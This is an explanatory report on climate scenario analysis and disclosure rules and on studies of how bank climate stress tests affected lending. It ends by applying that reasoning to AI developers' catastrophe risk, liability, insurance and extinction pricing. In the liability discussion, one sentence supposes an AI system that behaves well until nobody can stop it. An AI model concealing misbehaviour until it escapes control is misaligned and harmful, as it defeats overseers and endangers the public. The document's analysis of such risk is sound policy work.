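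An official scenario can also make a mild result look like proof of safety. A bank that runs the hottest NGFS scenario and reports a small loss has shown only that it would survive the kinds of damage the models contain. Baer and colleagues warned of a "false sense of security". Nina Chen, who was the chief climate risk officer at an American federal bank regulator until March 2025, writes in *The blind men and the climate scenario elephant* that ready-made scenarios can lead to complacency when people misread the results. Mark Campanale, the head of Carbon Tracker, told the University of Exeter that many investors treat scenario analysis as a box to tick. These are expert opinions, and nobody has measured how common the mistake is.

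The NGFS tells users to consider extreme risks that its scenarios may not capture, and says that neither it nor its members are liable for how anyone uses the scenarios. Firms remain responsible for managing their own risks. But a risk manager who adds a harsher scenario has to defend it to the board, while one who uses the official set can cite the central banks behind it. Baer and colleagues advise firms to make the official scenarios more disruptive by changing their assumptions, but a firm has little reason to do so if its supervisor accepts the standard version.

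## How were climate disclosure rules built, and how well have they lasted?

Carney's first remedy in his 2015 speech was better disclosure by companies, and work on voluntary guidance began within months. By 2023 that guidance had grown into an international standard, and by 2024 the European Union and the United States had both adopted their own rules. Since then the United States has moved to repeal its rule, which never took effect, and the EU has exempted most of the companies it had meant to cover. Dozens of other countries are still adopting the international standard. Few companies report how their plans would fare under climate scenarios, which has been a weakness of disclosure throughout.

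### What the Task Force asked for

In December 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). It had 32 members from the private sector under Michael Bloomberg, the founder of the financial data company. TCFD's *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2017) divides what a company should publish into four areas, often called pillars:

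- Governance covers how the board and managers oversee climate risks.
- Strategy covers how those risks affect the company's business and financial plans.
- Risk management covers how the company finds, assesses and handles them.
- Metrics and targets covers what the company measures, such as its emissions, and the goals it sets.

The four pillars contain 11 disclosures. One, under strategy, is a description of how well a company's plans would hold up in different climate scenarios, "including a 2°C or lower scenario" (TCFD Knowledge Hub, *Recommended Disclosures*). An oil company, for example, would explain whether it could still make money if governments held warming to 2°C and the world burned much less oil.

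The company chooses the scenarios. It also decides what counts as short, medium and long term, although under the guidance it should consider how long its assets will last. A refinery can run for decades, so its owner should look much further ahead than the three years that Carney found typical of credit ratings.

The recommendations had no legal force. More than 100 companies, with a combined market value of over $3.3 trillion, backed them at launch, and by 2023 over 4,800 organisations had done so, according to Accounting Today's *As TCFD winds down, more companies are making climate disclosures*. An organisation could declare its support without publishing all 11 disclosures.

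### From guidance to law

Britain was among the first countries to put the recommendations into its rules. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, applied them to companies with a premium listing in 2021, and to other listed companies and asset managers in 2022, according to the timeline in its *Sustainability reporting requirements*. The rule for listed companies was "comply or explain", meaning a company could omit a disclosure if it explained why.

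The international standard came from the IFRS Foundation, a private body whose accounting standards companies use in much of the world. In 2021 it created the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which received more than 1,400 comment letters on its drafts and published two standards in June 2023. IFRS S1 covers sustainability in general and IFRS S2 covers climate, and both incorporate the Task Force's recommendations. FSB's *Progress Report on Climate-Related Disclosures* (2023) describes the concessions the ISSB made after the consultation, such as letting companies omit Scope 3 emissions, which come from their suppliers and from customers' use of their products, in their first year of reporting under the standards.

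A month later, the international association of securities regulators endorsed the standards and asked its 130 member jurisdictions, which regulate more than 95% of the world's financial markets, to consider using them. The standards are binding only in countries that adopt them.

IFRS S2 requires the scenario analysis that the Task Force had requested, but a company may use an approach "commensurate with its circumstances", according to the IFRS Foundation's factsheet. A small manufacturer might describe in words how a higher carbon price would affect it, while a large oil company would need detailed figures. A company must say whether its scenarios include one that matches the latest international climate agreement, but it doesn't have to use one. The standard also sets no minimum severity for scenarios, so a company can comply without considering one that would ruin it.

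The EU went further with its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which took effect in 2023. The directive covered any EU company that exceeded at least two of these thresholds: 250 employees, €50 million of yearly turnover and €25 million of total assets. The European Commission expected about 50,000 companies to report under it, starting with the largest.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, adopted its climate disclosure rule in March 2024 by a vote of 3 to 2. It had already dropped a proposal to make companies report Scope 3 emissions. The rule didn't require companies to run scenarios. A company had to describe a scenario only if it had used one and concluded from the results that a climate risk was likely to materially affect its business.

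### Materiality

"Material" is the central term in disclosure law. Information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to change investors' decisions. When an event may never happen, American courts judge whether it is material by considering both how likely it is and how large its effects would be.

Suppose a chemical company earns a profit of $50 million a year. A leak at its plant would cost the company $200 million in repairs and fines, and would do another $5 billion of damage to people nearby. If the managers think there is a 5% chance of a leak each year, the company's expected loss is:

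0.05 × $200 million = $10 million a year

That is a fifth of its profit, and investors would certainly want to know. If the managers put the chance at 0.1%, the expected loss is much smaller:

0.001 × $200 million = $0.2 million a year

The managers could then honestly decide that the leak is immaterial and not mention it. A materiality test therefore works badly when managers underestimate a risk, which is also when they could learn most from a scenario. The Task Force wanted every company to report on governance and risk management, but it let companies apply a materiality test to the strategy disclosures, including the one on scenarios. So a company that thought climate change hardly mattered to it had grounds to skip the scenario analysis that might have changed its mind.

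Neither calculation includes the $5 billion of damage to the neighbours. Under IFRS S2 and American law, harm to other people counts only to the extent that it might cost the company money, for example through a lawsuit, a tax or lost customers.

The EU uses a wider test called double materiality. A company must report anything that could significantly affect its finances, and any significant effect it has on people or the environment. The chemical company would have to report the danger it poses to its neighbours even if it never expected to pay them. The neighbours could use the report in court, but publishing it does not by itself make the company pay.

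### What companies actually published

The Task Force checked the reports of large companies in eight industries each year. The last check covered reports for 2022 from 1,365 companies. Of these, 90% made at least one of the 11 disclosures, according to the research firm Verdantix, and 58% made at least five, according to TCFD (2023). Only 4% made all 11, the same share as a year earlier.

The most common disclosure, made by 71% of companies, was the measurements they used to assess climate risk. Companies were least likely to report how their strategy would hold up under different scenarios, and many said this was too difficult, according to the consultancy summary *TCFD 2023 Final Status Report and Next Steps*. An earlier status report found that most companies gave no information about specific scenarios, according to FM magazine's *Engagement, consistency key to bridging climate reporting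 gaps*.

Asset managers had the same trouble. Depending on their size, 8% to 27% reported on resilience under scenarios, and 32% said they planned to. Another consultancy's summary, *TCFD Publishes 2023 Status Report*, explains that most would have to pay an outside firm for the analysis, and that there was little data on privately owned companies. Banks had similar gaps in their data during the supervisors' exercises, but the supervisors required them to produce an answer anyway.

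The Task Force counted whether a company had addressed an item, which is a poor measure of how useful the information was. Researchers have tried to measure usefulness by using language models to classify the text of company reports. In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (2022), Bingler, Kraus and colleagues trained a model called ClimateBERT on thousands of sentences from climate disclosures and used it to classify the reports of companies that supported the Task Force. They concluded that this support was mostly cheap talk, and that companies chose to report mainly climate information of little financial importance. They thought only mandatory rules would solve the problem.

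In a later study of large listed companies, the same researchers measured the share of each company's climate commitments that were vague. A company whose report had 40 passages making commitments, 30 of them with no specific action or figure, would score 0.75. Companies that investors had singled out for pressure tended to score lower, but general support for a climate initiative had no such link. Companies with higher scores tended to have faster-growing emissions. These are correlations, and a model can misread a sentence, but the results fit the Task Force's finding that companies left out the hardest item most often.

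Mandatory reports can also go unread. British asset managers had to publish a climate report for each investment product, but in June 2026 the FCA called these reports "too long and complicated" for ordinary investors. Large investors usually asked the firms for the information directly, according to Mondaq's *FCA consults on simplifying product level climate disclosure requirements* (2026). The FCA replaced the reports with lighter requirements in September.

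### The American retreat

The Federal Reserve, which supervises the largest American banks, left the NGFS on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump's second inauguration. It said the group's work had spread beyond the Federal Reserve's legal mandate. Most other members stayed. In October 2025 American bank regulators also withdrew their guidance on how large banks should manage climate risk.

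Opponents challenged the SEC's rule in several courts, and the SEC suspended it on 4 April 2024, less than a month after adopting it. In March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC stopped defending the rule. The appeals court then declined to decide the case and said it was up to the SEC to repeal, change or defend it, as ESG Today's *SEC Launches Formal Process to Rescind Corporate Climate Reporting Rules* reports.

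On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the whole rule. Its *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) argues that the agency had no legal authority to adopt the rule, and that the rule's costs outweighed any benefit to investors. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Rescission*, the SEC's chairman, Atkins (2026), added that disclosure rules should avoid "the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". That objection would apply equally to a disclosure rule meant to make AI developers more careful.

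Supporters of repeal can point out that companies must disclose material climate risks anyway. The law firm Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) confirms that the older rules on risk factors and fraud would still apply. But public pension managers told the SEC that the 2024 rule would provide valuable information that investors can't always get otherwise, according to *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* (Chemnick, 2026). Both claims can be true, because the older rules let each company decide which risks are material. A company that wrongly judges a risk immaterial will leave it out, and companies that do disclose a risk may describe it in terms that investors can't compare.

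The comment period ended on 3 August 2026, and by the autumn the SEC had not announced a final decision. Repealing a rule requires much the same procedure as adopting one, so this one has formally remained in place for more than two years. That procedure gave the rule no practical protection, however, because the SEC could suspend it in a day.

California tried to fill part of the gap with a law requiring large companies that do business in the state to publish reports on their climate risks. A federal appeals court has suspended the law while a legal challenge proceeds, according to the law firm Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026).

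Voluntary promises lasted no better. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which banks formed in 2021 with United Nations backing, asked members to align their lending with net zero emissions by 2050. Republican politicians accused the banks of acting together against oil and gas companies. The six largest American banks left around the start of 2025, several large European banks followed, and the remaining members voted to close the alliance that October. Members lost little by leaving, and American banks that stayed faced political attacks and possible lawsuits.

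### How Europe and Britain cut back

The EU kept its directive but narrowed it sharply. Under an amendment that took effect on 18 March 2026, EU companies must report only if they have more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Omnibus I Directive* (2026) estimates that this removes about 90% of the companies originally covered, while the consultancy Greenstep's *CSRD and Omnibus* (2026) puts the figure at about 80%. These estimates would leave between 5,000 and 10,000 of the 50,000 companies the Commission had expected the directive to cover.

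The directive still covers large companies, which account for much of the economy, so the share of information lost is smaller than the share of companies dropped. But a company's size is only a rough guide to how much harm it can do. A chemical company with 900 employees can poison a river, and the directive no longer requires it to report that risk.

In July 2026 the Commission also shortened the reporting standards, removing more than 60% of the mandatory items and more than 70% of all items, according to Mayer Brown's *European Commission Adopts Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* (2026). The Commission kept double materiality, according to EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting* (2026). Neither the European Parliament nor member state governments objected before the 4 September deadline, so the new standards needed only formal publication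 before they could take effect.

One postponement that matters particularly for scenarios covers "anticipated financial effects", a company's figures for what future risks could cost it. According to the accounting firm Grant Thornton, the companies that began reporting first can now omit these figures until their reports for 2028, and the others can omit them for their first two years of reporting. Investors will therefore learn which risks a company considers important well before they learn how much it thinks those risks would cost.

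Britain has softened its plans too. In January 2026 the FCA proposed requiring listed companies to report under the British version of IFRS S2, allowing "comply or explain" only for Scope 3 emissions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA consults on aligning listed issuers sustainability disclosures with international standards*. The final rules, in the FCA's *PS26/19* (2026), apply "comply or explain" to everything. They cover accounting periods that start in 2027 or later, so the first reports will appear in 2028. The new standards are more detailed than the Task Force's recommendations, but a company that finds scenario analysis too difficult can still skip it and explain why.

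### The countries still adopting the standards

Adoption has continued outside the United States and the EU. By 22 April 2026, 28 jurisdictions had adopted the ISSB's standards and another 12 planned to, according to S&P Global (2026). The IFRS Foundation's first 17 profiles of jurisdictions that had settled their approach covered both rich and poorer countries, including Australia, Brazil, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zambia. Fourteen of the 17 aimed to adopt the standards in full, and two were adopting only the climate part, according to ESG Today's *IFRS Says 36 Jurisdictions Are Moving Towards Using ISSB Sustainability Reporting Standards*.

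These rules reach some American companies, because a multinational may have to report in other countries where it operates, whatever the SEC decides. Many also continue to report voluntarily, according to Cooley. However, S&P Global's total counts a country that merely allows companies to use the standards the same as one that requires every listed company to follow them.

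## Did climate scenarios and disclosure change lending, investment or prices?

Banks that took part in climate exercises published more about climate risk afterwards, and some of them lent less to polluting companies. Researchers haven't found that those companies then polluted less. The evidence on disclosure rules is somewhat stronger. French investors subject to one such rule held fewer fossil fuel shares and bonds, and British companies subject to another cut their emissions.

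Better measurement, changed portfolios and less harm are separate outcomes that are easy to confuse. Suppose a bank works out for the first time that a high carbon price would bankrupt a cement maker it lends to. It has measured a risk better. If it then refuses to renew the loan, its portfolio has changed. But if another bank makes the loan instead, the cement maker emits as much carbon as before.

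Most of the studies compare banks or investors subject to a new exercise or rule with others that were not, before and after it began. If tested banks' lending to polluters falls by 5% while other banks' rises by 3%, the researchers attribute a fall of about 8% to the exercise. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is uncertain because supervisors mostly tested the largest banks.

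### What banks measured and published

*Transparency and Real Effects of Climate Stress Tests for Banks* (Bischof, Giese and colleagues, 2025) studied 230 of the largest listed banks in Europe from 2017 to 2022. Of these, 55 had taken part in a British, French or EU climate stress test. The researchers searched each bank's reports for 35 items that the ECB expected banks to disclose, such as whether the bank considered climate when it judged credit risk. The tested banks went from disclosing about 8 items to about 20, and the others from about 4 to 10.

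About half of the tested banks accounted for the whole difference in disclosure, while the rest improved no faster than untested banks. Disclosure grew most at banks that already had a board committee for environmental and social issues, lent more to high emitters, or got more climate questions from financial analysts. The exercises therefore seem to have increased disclosure mainly at banks that already had a reason to care about climate risk.

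Some of the improvement may also have come from ordinary supervision. The ECB published its list of expectations in 2020 and directly supervises the largest euro-area banks, so even without an exercise, those banks had more reason than small ones to follow the list.

*Climate stress tests, bank lending, and the transition to the carbon-neutral economy* (Fuchs, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found a similar change in what bankers talked about, based on 2,322 transcripts of banks' calls with investors. After the French exercise, participating banks talked about carbon emissions more often than other banks did, and were more likely to mention discussing the transition with their borrowers. Neither study tested whether the banks' estimates became more accurate.

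### Four studies of lending

Fuchs and colleagues also studied lending after the French exercise, and Bischof and colleagues studied borrowers after all the European exercises. Two other papers cover the ECB's 2022 exercise. *Bank lending implications of climate stress tests* (Gschossmann, Kok and De Cicco) examines the amount of credit, and *Stress Testing European Banks’ Transition Risk and Lending Behavior* (de Bandt, Nefzi and Werner, 2026) examines mainly interest rates.

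| Study | Data | Comparison group | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs and colleagues | 1,673 large loans to French companies, 2015–23 | French and foreign banks outside the exercise | 38% more lending to high emitters, at rates 0.16 points higher |
| Gschossmann and colleagues | Individual bank loans in the euro area | Banks outside the exercise | Less credit to high-emitting industries |
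| Bischof and colleagues | 66,669 borrowers, mostly private companies | Borrowers with no tested bank | None on the amount borrowed |
| de Bandt and colleagues | More than 2 million observations on new loans | Smaller euro-area banks | None on how interest rates varied with emissions |

The French result is surprising, because we might expect a bank to lend less to a borrower it has just learned is riskier. Fuchs and colleagues think the exercise taught banks to take a longer view of these companies and to finance their transition at a price. They found that the increase came in loans of more than three years, which supports this explanation. Participating banks also became 8 to 9 percentage points more likely to give a high emitter a "green" loan, meaning one that paid for something like a wind farm or had an interest rate that depended on environmental targets.

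The size of the increase depends heavily on how the researchers define a high emitter. Total emissions partly reflect a company's size, and when Fuchs and colleagues divided emissions by the company's assets, the increase in lending fell from 38% to 17%. Only nine banking groups took part, and the effect was concentrated in those that had signed the United Nations' principles for responsible banking, which might have changed their lending anyway. The period also included the pandemic and the start of the war in Ukraine, although leaving out 2022 and 2023 gave similar results.

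Gschossmann and colleagues found the opposite effect on credit after the ECB's exercise. The banks they studied also lend to small companies, whereas the French sample consisted of syndicated loans, which several banks make together, averaging $600 million. Small borrowers lost more credit than large ones. A bank may keep lending to a large oil company but drop a small haulage firm, which would explain much of the difference between the two results.

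Only the banks that had done best in the ECB's exercise measurably cut their lending. If they did so because they had good models, the exercise could eventually have the same effect on other banks as their models improve. But banks whose managers already worried about climate change might have both scored well and cut their lending for that reason, in which case the exercise contributed less to the cuts.

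### How much did borrowing costs change?

De Bandt and colleagues found that the average relationship between a company's emissions and its interest rate hardly changed after the ECB's exercise. When they split this result into several parts, two nearly cancelled out. The tested banks shifted new lending away from their more polluting existing customers, and they also made interest rates depend more on emissions for customers who were joining or leaving the bank. A new customer with emissions one standard deviation above average paid about 0.1 percentage points more. Rates for continuing customers changed little.

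This breakdown is less certain than the average. When the researchers accounted for French banks' earlier exercise, the shift among existing customers almost disappeared and the effect on joining and leaving customers shrank. They also had to estimate each company's emissions from its country, industry and size, so their data would not show whether a bank charged a clean steelmaker less than a dirty one of the same size in the same country.

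All the banks in the ECB's exercise answered a questionnaire and supplied data, but only 41 had to estimate their losses under the scenarios. De Bandt and colleagues found little sign that those 41 changed their lending more than the rest. Much of the exercise's effect on lending may therefore have come from supervisors asking for data and paying attention, which they could do without a scenario.

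The price changes were also small compared with the harm. In the French study, a rate increase of 0.16 percentage points on a loan of average size would cost the borrower:

0.0016 × $600 million = $960,000 a year

The average mining, oil or gas company in that study emitted about 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so the extra interest comes to roughly 10 cents a tonne. Even if the company had ten such loans, it would pay only about $1 a tonne, whereas the carbon price in the Bank of England's early-action scenario started at about $30. The higher rate may be a fair charge for the bank's own risk, but it gives the company very little reason to emit less.

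Other research suggests larger but still modest effects. In an earlier review of ten papers on bank lending, de Bandt and others found that most estimated a rise in loan rates of 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points after a shock to transition risk. Some papers used small samples, and some did not control for differences in borrowers' ordinary credit risk.

The European supervisors published climate results only for groups of banks, so investors in bank shares had little to react to. Bischof and colleagues add that investors might ignore even results for individual banks, either because the losses are so far in the future or because investors expect governments to rescue the banks.

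### Disclosure by investors and companies

The best-known study of investors, *Showing off cleaner hands* (Mésonnier and Nguyen, 2021), examines a French law that took effect in January 2016. The law required insurers, pension funds and asset managers to report each year on their climate risks and what they were doing to limit climate change. The requirement did not cover banks, so the study compared the covered investors with French banks, as well as with financial institutions in the rest of the euro area. The covered investors cut their holdings of fossil fuel companies' shares and bonds by about 40% relative to the others.

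IFR's *Mandatory disclosure cuts investors’ fossil fuel exposure* puts the reduction at about €28 billion. That is much larger than the effects of the climate exercises, and it followed from a duty to report that set no limit on what anyone could own. However, the law took effect just after the December 2015 climate summit in Paris, when French investors may have been under unusual public pressure. Including French banks in the comparison group accounts for some of that pressure, but campaigners and customers may have pressed asset managers harder than banks. The researchers also had only totals for each type of investor in each country, so they could not see which institutions sold.

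In a 2014 study of large American companies, Ella Mae Matsumura and two co-authors found that each additional thousand tonnes of annual emissions was associated with a market value about $212,000 lower. Companies that disclosed their emissions were also worth more than similar companies that didn't. This gives companies a reason to disclose as well as to emit less. But disclosure was voluntary, and well-run companies may be both more valuable and more willing to publish their emissions. The data came from 2006 to 2008, when investors had some reason to expect an American carbon price. They may have been pricing a future law, as Carney later hoped they would, rather than the harm itself.

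### Did dropped borrowers find other lenders?

Displacement can make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose tested and untested banks each lend 100 to polluting companies. The tested banks cut their lending to 90, and the companies they drop borrow the missing 10 from the untested banks:

Tested banks: 100 → 90

Untested banks: 100 → 110

Total: 200 → 200

A researcher who compares the two groups will estimate a fall of 20%, although polluters can borrow as much as before. The same problem arises if French insurers sell their oil shares to German funds in the comparison group. IFR's article describes the €28 billion as money stopped from flowing into the fossil fuel sector, which is true only if nobody else provided it. When an investor sells existing shares in an oil company, the company is worse off only if the sale lowers the price at which it can sell new shares.

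Bischof and colleagues looked for displacement among borrowers. Borrowing did not change for the average customer of a tested bank. But the third of customers with the highest emissions for their size reduced their long-term loans by about 10%, while cleaner customers borrowed more. The reductions came mainly at banks that had greatly increased their climate disclosure. Other tested banks increased their long-term lending, and banks that no supervisor had tested appear to have done the same.

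However, borrowers did not fully replace the lost credit. High-emitting customers of the more open banks grew about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than similar customers of other tested banks and invested less in buildings and machinery, which suggests they could not easily find another lender on the same terms.

These results depend on rough data about who lent to whom. Bischof and colleagues knew which banks a company used at some time during the period, but not when each relationship began or ended, or how much each bank lent. More than 62,000 of their 66,669 borrowers used a tested bank, which left few companies for comparison. They also sorted the tested banks by how much their disclosure grew. The banks chose how much to disclose, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

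Brazil's supervisor adopted a stronger policy, tying banks' capital requirements to environmental risk. In a study reviewed by de Bandt and colleagues, Faruk Miguel, Alvaro Pedraza and Claudia Ruiz-Ortega (2024) found that large banks, which the rule affected most, cut their credit to the exposed industries. Smaller banks replaced part of that credit, and the industries' output and emissions did not change significantly.

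Ordinary stress tests have had the same weakness. After the 2009 American test, the tested banks participated less in large corporate loans, and European and untested American banks filled much of the gap. When later tests led large banks to cut back on risky small-business lending, smaller banks gained customers.

### Did emissions fall?

Fuchs and colleagues tracked high-emitting companies that had borrowed from a bank in the French exercise. The following year, these companies were 49 percentage points more likely to have a target for cutting emissions and 25 points more likely to sell products described as eco-friendly. They also got more of their energy from renewable sources. But their direct and total emissions did not grow more slowly than before, and they did not drop polluting suppliers.

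The researchers suggest that real reductions take longer to appear. This is plausible, since a steelmaker can announce a target quickly but may need ten years to replace a furnace. The companies may also have set targets just to satisfy their banks. The researchers' data end in 2023, which is too early to settle this.

Bischof and colleagues found that the banks that increased disclosure the most also reduced the estimated emissions linked to their lending, compared with other tested banks. But a bank can do this by replacing a high-emitting borrower with a low-emitting one, without any change in total emissions.

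Evidence that emissions did fall comes from a rule that applied directly to the companies producing them. From 2013 Britain required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Benedikt Downar and co-authors (2021) compared these companies' industrial plants with plants elsewhere in Europe whose owners did not have to do this. Emissions from the British companies' plants fell by about 8% relative to the other plants, without a significant loss of profit margin. Each plant's emissions were already public, so the rule mainly made companies add them up and publish the total under their own names.

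A rule for AI developers would be closer to the British one, because it would apply to the company that creates the danger. But the plants in this study all belonged to the EU's emissions trading system, in which a company needs a permit for every tonne it emits and can sell any it does not use. Their owners therefore saved money by cutting emissions, whereas an AI developer does not automatically receive a financial reward for making its product safer. The system also limited total emissions, so the fall at the British companies' plants could have left permits for other plants to use, partly offsetting the reduction. Other changes in Britain during those years may also have contributed to the fall.

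### Capital requirements and penalties

The climate exercises did not automatically raise any bank's capital requirement. The ECB put more pressure on banks through deadlines. It published its expectations in 2020 and had banks assess themselves against them in 2021. A 2022 review still found substantial deficiencies, so the ECB gave each bank a series of deadlines, with full compliance due by the end of 2024. It also turned some expectations into binding decisions and warned banks that missing a deadline could bring a daily penalty.

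In November 2025 the ECB fined the Spanish bank ABANCA €187,650 for not adequately working out which climate risks mattered to its business. It was the first climate-related fine the ECB had disclosed (ESG Today, *ECB Fines Spanish Bank ABANCA for Not Meeting Climate Risk Expectations*). ABANCA was in breach for 65 days in 2024, so the fine came to about €2,900 a day (Reuters, *ECB fines ABANCA for noncompliance with climate decision*, 2025). In February 2026 the ECB fined the French bank Crédit Agricole €7,551,050, about 40 times as much, for a similar failure (Disruption Banking, *ECB imposes periodic penalty payments on Crédit Agricole*, 2026).

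Both penalties were for poor measurement. A bank that carefully documented its exposure to coal companies and kept lending to them would have met this requirement. The penalties show that a supervisor can make firms examine a risk they would rather ignore, if it has legal power over them and is willing to use it. They came too late to explain the changes in lending that Bischof and colleagues found up to 2022, although banks may already have expected the ECB to become stricter.

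The ECB can affect prices more directly through the loans it makes to banks. A bank that borrows from the ECB has to pledge assets as security, called collateral, and the ECB decides how much the bank can borrow against each asset. A "climate factor" can reduce the value the ECB assigns to assets that a sudden transition would hurt, so the bank can borrow less against them. In July 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it would extend these factors to loans that banks have made to companies. This would give banks a financial reason to prefer borrowers that are better prepared for the transition, but only a weak one for a bank with plenty of other collateral.

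## Can investors price a catastrophe that would fall mostly on others?

Investors can price only the losses from a catastrophe that they would bear themselves. The French banks in the climate exercise similarly had reason to charge heavy polluters only for the banks' own risk. A scenario may convince an AI developer's owners that a catastrophe is more likely than they thought, and the share price may then fall, but it still won't reflect any harm that the company would never have to pay for. Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would remain to collect on any investment.

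### What a scenario can correct

The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. A developer is worth $1.75 trillion, about the value of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after its first day on the stock market in November 2026. Each year there is a 0.5% chance that the developer's systems do $20 trillion of harm to other people. The expected harm is:

0.005 × $20 trillion = $100 billion a year

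Because of limited liability, shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, so their expected loss is at most:

0.005 × $1.75 trillion = $8.75 billion a year

If the shareholders wrongly believe that the chance is only 0.1%, they expect to lose $1.75 billion a year. A convincing scenario that raised their estimate to 0.5% would increase that expected loss by $7 billion, but they would still have no financial reason to care about the other $91.25 billion.

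The difference matters when the company decides how much to spend on safety. A measure that halves the risk is worth about $0.9 billion a year to shareholders who believe the chance is 0.1%, and about $4.4 billion to shareholders who know it is 0.5%. If the second group had to pay for all the harm, the measure would be worth $50 billion to them. The table shows which measures shareholders would support.

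| Yearly cost of halving the risk | Owners who think the chance is 0.1% | Owners who know it is 0.5% | Owners who must pay for all the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | Support | Support | Support |
| $3 billion | Oppose | Support | Support |
| $10 billion | Oppose | Oppose | Support |

The scenario changes the decision in the second row. In the third row, the owners turn down a measure that would prevent five times as much harm as it costs, even though they understand the risk perfectly.

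### Companies that cannot pay

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell showed that such a company takes too little care and does too much of the dangerous activity. It also has little reason to buy insurance, which would mostly cover damages it could not have paid.

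The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the courts would treat a safety measure costing $5 billion a year as reasonable care. Halving the risk would gain the owners in the example only $4.4 billion, but they would adopt the measure because it would free them from the whole $8.75 billion of expected liability. This depends on courts knowing what reasonable care is, which is hard when the technology changes every few months.

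The victims would also recover much less than the shareholders lost. A company's market value is what investors think its future profits are worth, and most of that would vanish after a catastrophe. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public, which is less than 1% of $20 trillion. Leases and other deals also commit Anthropic to spending $900 billion on computing, according to KSL's *Anthropic surges after biggest IPO on record*, so some of its suppliers might be claiming the same money.

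In a 2024 paper on tort law and AI, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making developers pay for a catastrophe in advance, through damages for smaller accidents. He would hold them strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems, so they would pay even if they had been careful. Courts would add punitive damages when an accident showed that something much worse could have happened.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that costs $1 billion, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a related catastrophe that costs $20 trillion. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $2 billion. No court could collect $20 trillion afterwards, but it could collect the $2 billion through the smaller accident:

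$2 billion / 0.1 = $20 billion in punitive damages

The developer would then face a 1 in 10 chance of paying $21 billion, which a company worth $1.75 trillion could afford. Its expected cost would be $2.1 billion, equal to the combined expected harm from the accident and the catastrophe.

Weil's proposal would move the cost onto the owners, which a scenario would not. But it works only if smaller, related accidents happen first. If a system behaved well until nobody could stop it, courts would have no earlier case in which to award damages. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. In the United States, the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards could exceed a single-digit multiple of compensation, and in this example the multiple is 20.

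### How much insurers could cover

Insurance could in principle make a developer answerable for losses greater than its own assets, but only up to the amount its insurers could pay. In its prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling them shares, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also told investors that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (reported in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

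The warning is plausible. The broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had about $715 billion in capital at the end of 2024. Spending all of it on the catastrophe in the example would cover less than 4% of the harm and leave nothing for other disasters, such as hurricanes.

Insurers can promise more than they hold when their customers have accidents at different times. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 1% annual chance of a $100 million claim, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. But if all the claims would instead come from one flaw in a widely used AI model, the insurer faces a 1% annual chance of paying $100 billion at once. The average cost is the same in both cases, but only the first is easy to insure.

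Insurance has already fallen short at a much smaller scale. Anthropic's policies did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, expects the AI insurance market to develop slowly. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* compares it with cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to mature. Even then, cyber insurers had no good way to verify how safe their customers were, so they could charge for the risk but did little to reduce it.

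### Why no investment can pay out on extinction

An investor who fears that an accident will bankrupt an AI developer can sell the developer's shares and buy government bonds. This does not protect against extinction, because the bonds would be worthless too, and nobody would be alive to collect on a bet against the shares. Fear of extinction therefore gives investors no reason to prefer one investment to another, though it does give them reason to save less and spend more now.

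Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, used this reasoning to look for signs of AI in interest rates. If people expect to die soon, they have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract their money. People also save less if they expect AI to make them much richer. A standard formula in economics combines the two effects:

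real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + risk aversion × growth

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. Take impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and risk aversion of 1, which means that an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who is twice as rich:

No chance of extinction: 1% + 0% + 1 × 2% = 3%

A 0.5% yearly chance of extinction: 1% + 0.5% + 1 × 2% = 3.5%

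No chance of extinction and growth of 30% a year: 1% + 0% + 1 × 30% = 31%

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Chow and colleagues define success with it as growth of 30% a year. They tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and with forecasters' surveys from 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates.

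When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in an online post, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was far off or the markets were badly wrong about it.

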